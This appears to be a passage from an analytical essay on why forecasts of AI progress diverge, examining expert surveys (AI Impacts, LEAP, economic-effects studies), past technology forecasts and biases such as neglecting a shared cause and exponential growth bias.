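Amodei thinks AI will often find ways to speed up medical testing. It might develop laboratory tests that replace some animal experiments, or improve how trials work. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs help only a little, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, and regulators authorized the first COVID vaccines in less than a year. His argument is convincing for treatments that work quickly and well,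 but less so for preventing Alzheimer's. A prevention trial has to last until enough people in the untreated group fall ill, unless researchers find an early sign of the disease that regulators will accept instead.

Long trials delay cures without necessarily reducing their number. If hospitals could test a hundred drugs at once, the first approvals would take just as long, but many could come together. The supply of patients, doctors and money would limit how many drugs hospitals could test at once.

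Even after approval, a product still has to be adopted. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. They expect the economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve suddenly. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

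A general AI capability saves more effort on some products than on others. A large language model makes it almost trivial to build a translation program, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself in a few hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction but took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people. Mistakes in hospitals can also kill. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

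Societies also decline to use some technology that already works. The Gradient's examples include trains on the London Underground that could run with fewer drivers or none, and nuclear power, whose share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. An AI that designed a better reactor would not remove the political obstacles to building it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that adoption is slow where safety matters but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact. A twenty-year delay would make a forecast of major change in the next decade wrong, but it would not make the eventual change any smaller. Delay would also matter more for some predicted advances than for others. A mathematical proof is complete once someone has checked it, and a cure helps its first patients on approval, but faster economic growth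 requires millions of firms to change how they work.

Because of these delays, the absence of new cures in 2026 is weak evidence about how general AI's abilities are. A general capability would produce proofs years before cures if trials are slow, but an ability confined to mathematics would also produce proofs without cures. Evidence from earlier stages of medical research could distinguish the two explanations sooner. If drugs proposed by general AI systems succeed more often in laboratory tests and early trials than drugs proposed by human teams, a forecaster could raise the estimated odds of later cures without waiting for final approvals.

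## How experts answer when one capability is split into parts

Surveys of AI researchers and economists can also show whether forecasts depend on how visible the shared cause is. Some questions describe one machine that can do everything, and others ask about its abilities or effects separately. Respondents know far more about AI or economics than the students in most of the experiments did. But nobody designed these surveys to study the effect of a shared cause, so the questions usually differ in several ways at once.

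### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 people answered in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. The 2016 survey was smaller. A question about safety research asked in all three surveys got 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023.

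The researchers asked about the automation of all human work in two ways. Some participants estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, with unaided machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be possible, with machines that could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined 2023 forecasts used answers from 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, the two groups probably had similar views about AI.

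| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues were surprised that the forecast for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the forecast for HLMI in every survey. As with the professionals in Istanbul who judged a diplomatic crisis, nobody gave both estimates, so no participant was inconsistent. The gap also doesn't show which date is wrong. Participants asked about HLMI may have thought too little about difficult jobs, or those asked about FAOL may have thought too little about a general machine.

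### Possible reasons for the gap

The statistical method is the easiest explanation to rule out. Each participant gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves to get the dates in the table. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the 2023 results changed little.

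The raw answers also show the gap. Half of the participants in each group estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and their median answers were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their median answers were 50% for HLMI within 40 years but only 10% for FAOL within 50 years.

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", whereas the FAOL group could allow for delays from a war or an economic collapse. This difference could explain part of the gap, but not plausibly all of it. If the two events were otherwise the same, even a 20% chance of no disruption would give FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). Participants would have had to consider a major disruption to science at least 80% likely.

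The name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) may also make people think of machines that have already replaced workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey told participants to disregard adoption. If specialists can read it this way, some participants probably did too, especially since the whole survey took only about 16 minutes. Their dates would then include the time employers and regulators need to accept the machines.

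The effect of question order is harder to separate from the effect of splitting work into occupations. Before the FAOL question, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for it. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first. Support theory predicts that the questions would make FAOL seem less likely, because each occupation is a way for full automation to fail. Thinking about the last occupation could also usefully correct participants' estimates, since FAOL can't arrive before that occupation is automatable.

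Participants may also have treated the automation of each occupation as a separate achievement. Suppose someone gives each occupation a 50% chance of becoming automatable within 20 years, and another 50% chance in every further 20 years if it has not yet done so. If one machine would take over all the occupations at once, the chance that all are automatable also reaches 50% in 20 years. For eight independent occupations, it reaches 50% at the time t that satisfies

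(1 − 0.5^(t/20))⁸ = 0.5

which is about 72 years. For a hundred occupations, it is about 144 years. The result for eight is close to the median answer of 70 years, but eight is an arbitrary number, and participants are unlikely to have done this calculation. The example shows only that neglecting a shared cause could produce a gap of the observed size.

In Adamczewski's analysis, the answers about occupations also divide into two groups, with many participants giving FAOL a probability close to zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others giving it a probability close to one. Their answers about HLMI never split so sharply. The first group may expect at least one job to remain unautomated, and the second may expect a single machine to take over every job, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

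Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, partly because people have reported the earlier HLMI date far more often. The median combined forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is a reasonable summary if the questions describe the same event, but it would be misleading if many FAOL participants were forecasting adoption.

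A simple experiment could show how much splitting HLMI into occupations affects experts' forecasts. Researchers could ask everyone the same HLMI question, with a random half estimating dates for several occupations first and the other half estimating them afterward. Until someone does this, the AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that experts' dates depend heavily on the form of the question, and weaker evidence that experts overlook a shared cause.

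Forecasts of the same event can differ widely depending on how the question is asked. In 2023, participants who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This is a reason not to treat any of the dates as precise, but it doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since the researchers used both formats in both groups.

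The researchers also revised their HLMI and FAOL forecasts more than their forecasts for many individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have concluded that AI was becoming more general without changing their minds much about each task. But they already expected most of the tasks fairly soon, so those dates had less room to move.

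AI Impacts does not seem to have published newer dates for HLMI or FAOL. In January 2026, its blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 survey but no later survey. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That finding concerns what researchers want, so it can't be used to update the dates.

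### Many achievements in one scenario

Some questions from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, recombine the parts. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as an attempt to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

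The Institute's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. An AI system had to be able to do these things about as cheaply and reliably as human professionals, but it didn't have to be widely used. Panelists therefore judged advances in writing, research, software and medicine as a single scenario.

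*Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the results, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, leaving 49% for a "moderate" scenario. Critics pointed out in the comments that the Institute had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was.

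The expected share of panelists who will choose rapid progress differs from the probability that most of them will choose it. If a forecaster is certain that the panel will be divided in 2030, with 23% choosing rapid progress, the probability of a majority for it is zero. Another forecaster may expect the panel to be unanimous but be unsure which scenario it will choose. In that case, an expected share of 23% means a 23% probability that the panel chooses rapid progress. With the same expected share, the probability of a majority could even be almost 46%, if either a narrow majority or nobody would choose rapid progress.

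The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and the announcement in December 2025. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. One of the researchers had defended the original wording by arguing that a future panel's judgment can settle questions with no objective answer, which makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the expected share of panelists is still not a probability.

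Panelists have to choose the scenario that best matches what has happened, so in 2030 they could choose the rapid one if AI has transformed software and research but has not cured any cancer. Even a probability that the panel chooses the rapid scenario would therefore not be the probability that everything in it happens. A forecaster who expects the achievements to arrive separately can still predict that a large share of panelists will choose that scenario.

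Critics also objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and panelists couldn't choose a scenario with less progress. The researcher replied that panelists who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. If people disagree this much about what AI can do now, panelists who gave the same answer may expect very different things.

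In the spring of 2026, the Institute asked a clearer question and reported the results in June. It asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability as 80%. If that agreement happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

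Together these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between those years. This is much closer to the AI Impacts date for HLMI than to the date for FAOL, even though the LEAP definition mentions every non-physical occupation. The word "occupation" alone does not seem to push experts' dates into the next century. The comparison is rough, because the LEAP definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to fail at some tasks, and its panelists answered about two and a half years later.

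In another question from the same survey, panelists used a single scale to compare the impact of everything AI might do by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

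LEAP shows that many experts take seriously a forecast that one technology will have very large effects. It can't show whether they would be more doubtful if the effects were presented as a list, because the Institute did not ask a separate group about each item in the rapid scenario. Comparing such a group's forecasts for each item with a forecast for the whole list would show how strongly experts think the achievements are linked.

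### Growth if rapid progress happens

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates belief in the capability from belief in its effects more directly. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy overall, then under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, similar to those in LEAP.

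The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%. These figures need some caution because participants were again predicting which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match.

The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, after inflation.

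| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

American growth had recently averaged about 2.4% a year. Under the economists' forecast for rapid progress, the economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger than in their overall forecast. But growth would still be slower than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973, and no group's median forecast came near the 30% a year that some writers on transformative AI have discussed.

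In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers can finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory. A participant who doubts that such AI will exist can give the scenario a low probability, but that doubt should not affect the conditional forecast, which assumes the scenario has happened. If that forecast is still only 3.5% growth, something other than a lack of such AI must be limiting growth.

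The economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 show how much each kind of doubt matters. Their median growth rates for slow, moderate and rapid progress were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches their overall forecast, although medians need not combine so neatly. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast only from 2.5% to 3.3%. One who kept the probability at 14% but expected 30% growth from rapid progress would raise it to about 6.2%. Doubt about the effects of the capability therefore does more to keep the forecast low than doubt about the capability does.

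The economists' written explanations support this reading. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, which are bottlenecks in the strict sense. Some of their other reasons, such as an aging population and trade wars, would reduce growth with or without AI, so they don't explain why the economists expect rapid AI progress to add so little growth.

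The economists' forecasts of AI use are more direct evidence that they expect slow adoption. If progress is rapid, they expect people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. People would therefore still work more than a third of their hours without AI twenty years after machines surpass humans at most tasks. In the same scenario, superforecasters expect AI to assist only 33% of working hours in 2050.

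Other factors could explain part of the modest growth. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stayed too close to it. Some participants may also have imagined weaker AI than the scenario describes. Judging by their explanations, those who departed from the scenario seem to have usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Slow robotics would be a bottleneck for construction or laboratory work, but a participant who assumes it has not fully accepted the scenario.

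GDP could also miss some benefits, such as those of a cheap cure that saves many lives but adds little to measured output. But the economists did not expect people to feel much better off either. They forecast that average life satisfaction in 2050, on a scale from 0 to 10, would be 6.5 with rapid progress and 6.7 with slow progress. The form of the question may also affect the answers. The experts in LEAP gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with growth close to its recent average. Comparing AI with famous inventions may lead people to think about the technology as a whole, while forecasting GDP leads them to think about past growth rates and slow-moving industries. The mismatch could also arise because the two surveys had different participants, or because a technology can change society a great deal before it raises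 growth.

### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues also measured whether economists disagree more about the arrival of the capability or about its effects. They combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into four parts. For growth in 2030, 79% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 16% came from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario. About 5% came from each economist's uncertainty over which scenario would happen, and 0.3% came from disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities.

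This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. But the last figure is very small partly because the conditional forecasts are modest. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only 0.13 points.

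The scenarios were also broad. One economist may picture the rapid-progress scenario as AI that barely passes the threshold, while another pictures something closer to Amodei's country of geniuses. The calculation would count the difference between their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics, even if they would agree if they pictured the same AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants described the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

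Individual economists were very uncertain about the effects. For 2045–2049, assuming rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. An economist can therefore give a median forecast of 3.5% and still take the possibility of much faster growth seriously.

The survey can't show how many breakthroughs the economists expect. Growth of 3.5% could come from many discoveries that spread slowly or a few that spread quickly. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking participants to assume the same level of AI capability and then asking about particular advances, such as a treatment that prevents Alzheimer's. Participants would estimate when an AI system will discover the treatment, when regulators will approve it and when most patients will receive it.

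## What past forecasts got wrong, and competing explanations

When a shared cause arrives, even forecasters who accounted for it should get many things wrong at once. In the opening example, a perfect forecaster gives each of the five breakthroughs a probability of 0.31. If the capability then arrives, about four of them happen, and the forecaster seems to have been far too pessimistic about all four. Simultaneous misses therefore suggest that the outcomes had a common cause, but they don't show that forecasters overlooked it.

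Nor does ignoring the link lower the estimate for any one breakthrough, unless the forecaster leaves the capability out altogether.

### Radio, lasers and the year 2000

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected cases of people who failed to see what a new technology was for. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to connect places wires could not reach, such as a ship and the shore, and did not foresee broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first saw no reason to patent the laser because they thought it had nothing to do with telephones. Telephone networks now run largely on laser light in glass fibers. The head of IBM saw little commercial use for the early computer.

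These people knew the technology existed, so they were wrong only about what would follow from it. But Rosenberg chose the cases because they were failures, so they can't show how common such failures are. Marconi also may never have thought of broadcasting, which is different from judging it unlikely.

A fixed list of forecasts is a better test. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication passed,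 far more than in the other eight fields.

One of the four best-rated forecasts was that lasers would have many applications. Kahn and Wiener named eight, including measuring, welding and communication, only seven years after the first working laser. People can evidently foresee that one technology will have many uses, at least when the technology already exists.

Some of the forecasts depended on one another. Two of the four worst predicted human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, and the longer kind could hardly arrive without the shorter. Cheaper electronics probably helped many of the computing and communication forecasts come true. But computers improved enormously by 2000, and most of the forecasts in other fields still failed. The computing forecasts may also have been easier, which is hard to check because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled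 experts in 1967 on how likely each innovation seemed.

Kahn and Wiener's probabilities for individual innovations were much too high. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, at odds as high as five to one in favor, or 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they put each item on the main list above 83%. If they gave each item 90%, they expected about 90 successes and got 45. Neglecting a shared cause can't explain the shortfall, because doing so doesn't change the expected number of successes.

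### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about benchmarks, and the fourth is about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

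| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. These figures exaggerate how wrong the forecasters were, because multiplying treats the four outcomes as independent when better language models raised all four scores. The results are closer to one surprise than to four. The Institute did not report any forecasts of the four outcomes together, so we can't tell how strongly participants thought they were linked.

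The same tournament participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by factors of 32 and 60. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain their AI forecasts. Faster-than-expected progress in AI also didn't bring faster-than-expected progress in these two technologies, although 2024 was early to expect it.

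Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. But individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Forecasters who do no better than these rules may well misjudge AI for the same reasons they misjudge other subjects, such as hydrogen.

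In an earlier series of contests, from 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters kept underestimating. The researchers may have seen a link that the superforecasters missed, or they may have known more about the newest models.

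### A Millennium Prize within a year

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. In August and September 2025, 277 experts in the LEAP surveys estimated how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

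About a year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The median forecast of 20% by 2030 looks much too low beside that result, but the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. That requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier, took more than seven years from publication to the prize. So the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, and the experts' 10% for that year was too high, even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

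In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The two-year rule nearly excluded 2027. The biggest influence on his forecasts for the later dates was Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland had to decide how far to believe a chief executive talking about his own company, and he was surprised that other panelists hadn't given the remark more weight.

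Hassabis was about two months too early, and a different company found the proof. According to LEAP, many panelists with high forecasts treated his remark as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly either did not mention it or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement.

Panelists with low forecasts often cited the historical record, in which mathematicians had solved one problem of the seven in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of another within t years is

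1 − e^(−t/25)

or about 18% in five years and 45% in fifteen. Mayland preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, roughly a century ago on average, which gives about 5% and 14%. These figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The median expert's 20% and 60% are higher, so the typical expert must have expected AI to speed things up. Reliance on the record may explain the lowest forecasts, but it can't be the whole explanation for the median.

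Other panelists doubted that one mathematical skill would carry over to another. They argued that students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a career and may need new concepts. This argument comes closest to neglecting a shared cause, because it treats success at contests and at research as separate achievements. But the panelists had considered the link and rejected it, for reasons that many mathematicians would have accepted in 2025.

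Forecasts on the website Metaculus were also cautious. In November 2025, 230 users gave a combined forecast of 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). A stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024), required an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

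### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a writer who also forecasts for LEAP, compared a wider set of predictions with what had happened by autumn 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public expected the least progress, that AI experts also expected too little, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

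In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Todd also predicted 23% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters also underestimated how long a task AI could complete. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

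So forecasters were wrong about mathematics, programming and sales at the same time. But most correctly predicted that AI would barely affect GDP or employment by now. This pattern is consistent with a shared cause that affects software quickly and the rest of the economy slowly. The measures of mathematics, programming and sales are also more alike than cures and new materials would be, because they all depend directly on how good the models are.

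Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would keep up the new pace or return to the old one, so he often forecast something in between. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If a score grows at a steady proportional rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

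Three of Todd's five formal forecasts held up, with results that fell or seemed likely to fall within his ranges. The other two, on mathematics and programming, were much too slow, which he attributes to underestimating how fast AI was improving. If he is right, he took the shared cause into account but underestimated it. A forecaster who treated mathematics, programming and sales as unrelated would probably have made a different mistake about each, some too high and some too low.

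Todd's own Millennium Prize forecast is a partial exception. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the prize problems by December 2027, partly because he suspected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. AI researchers had been more doubtful. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

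Other forecasts made around the same time were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of machine learning research was also close, but they underestimated the result on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual) and overestimated it on a programming benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual).

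Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others, so their view of general AI affected their predictions for particular tasks, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Believing that one general capability will drive progress on many tasks improves forecasts only if the forecaster is also right about when that capability will arrive.

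Some believers instead expected progress too soon. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI systems that take over programming and then AI research itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its figures for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

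### When chess stood for everything

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake and predicted breakthroughs too early. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music of real aesthetic value. He also expected machines "in a visible future" to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would drive an explosive development in science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

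Muehlhauser (2016), who traced these predictions to their original sources, quotes a history of the period on why chess seemed so important. The young researchers believed that the same underlying principles governed all intelligent behavior, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. They therefore expected that mastering chess would give them the basis for everything else. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but IBM had built it to play chess and it could do little else, so the win was little evidence of a general capability.

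The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as a first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward landing on the Moon.

Popular accounts exaggerate this optimism, though. Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser thinks the failures of the 1960s made researchers more cautious, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973.

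Later predictions were still poor. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. A forecaster in 2025 who knew this history had good reason to discount another confident claim. The panelists who thought Olympiad medals were weak evidence about the Millennium problems were making Dreyfus's argument, which had held up for decades but turned out to be wrong in their case within a year.

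### Growth curves and company claims

People who expect something that is doubling to grow by the same amount each year will underestimate it, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five years. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects it to keep adding 1 a year would predict 6. This error doesn't depend on several advances sharing a cause, and it would be just as large for one advance as for ten.

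Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner tested this in two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas summary *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Participants imagined AI and humans decades from now. They tended to underestimate AI's capabilities and rejected unwelcome conclusions even when these followed from their own predicted growth rates. The summary gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it how much of any real forecasting error the bias explains.

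Meikle illustrates the bias by asking whether people would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. He values the penny at more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

He attributes people's rejection of the conclusions to motivated reasoning, because most people do not want machines to be smarter than they are. If he is right, wishful thinking should also make people too confident of benefits they do want, such as a cure for Alzheimer's.

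The revenue forecasts are a useful test of growth bias because the baseline and the outcome are both known. Epoch AI's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple each year, so they were thinking exponentially. Some of the shortfall came from an outdated starting figure. But even tripling from about $6.4 billion, Epoch AI's corrected figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so these forecasters mainly got the growth rate wrong.

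Expecting growth to slow isn't always a bias, either. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal production, predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025) include this in a history of such predictions in *Making AI Inevitable*, and note that even Ray Kurzweil, a leading believer in accelerating progress, expects each technology to level off. His forecasts depend on a new technology taking over each time, so someone who doubts that this will happen can do the arithmetic correctly and still expect less progress.

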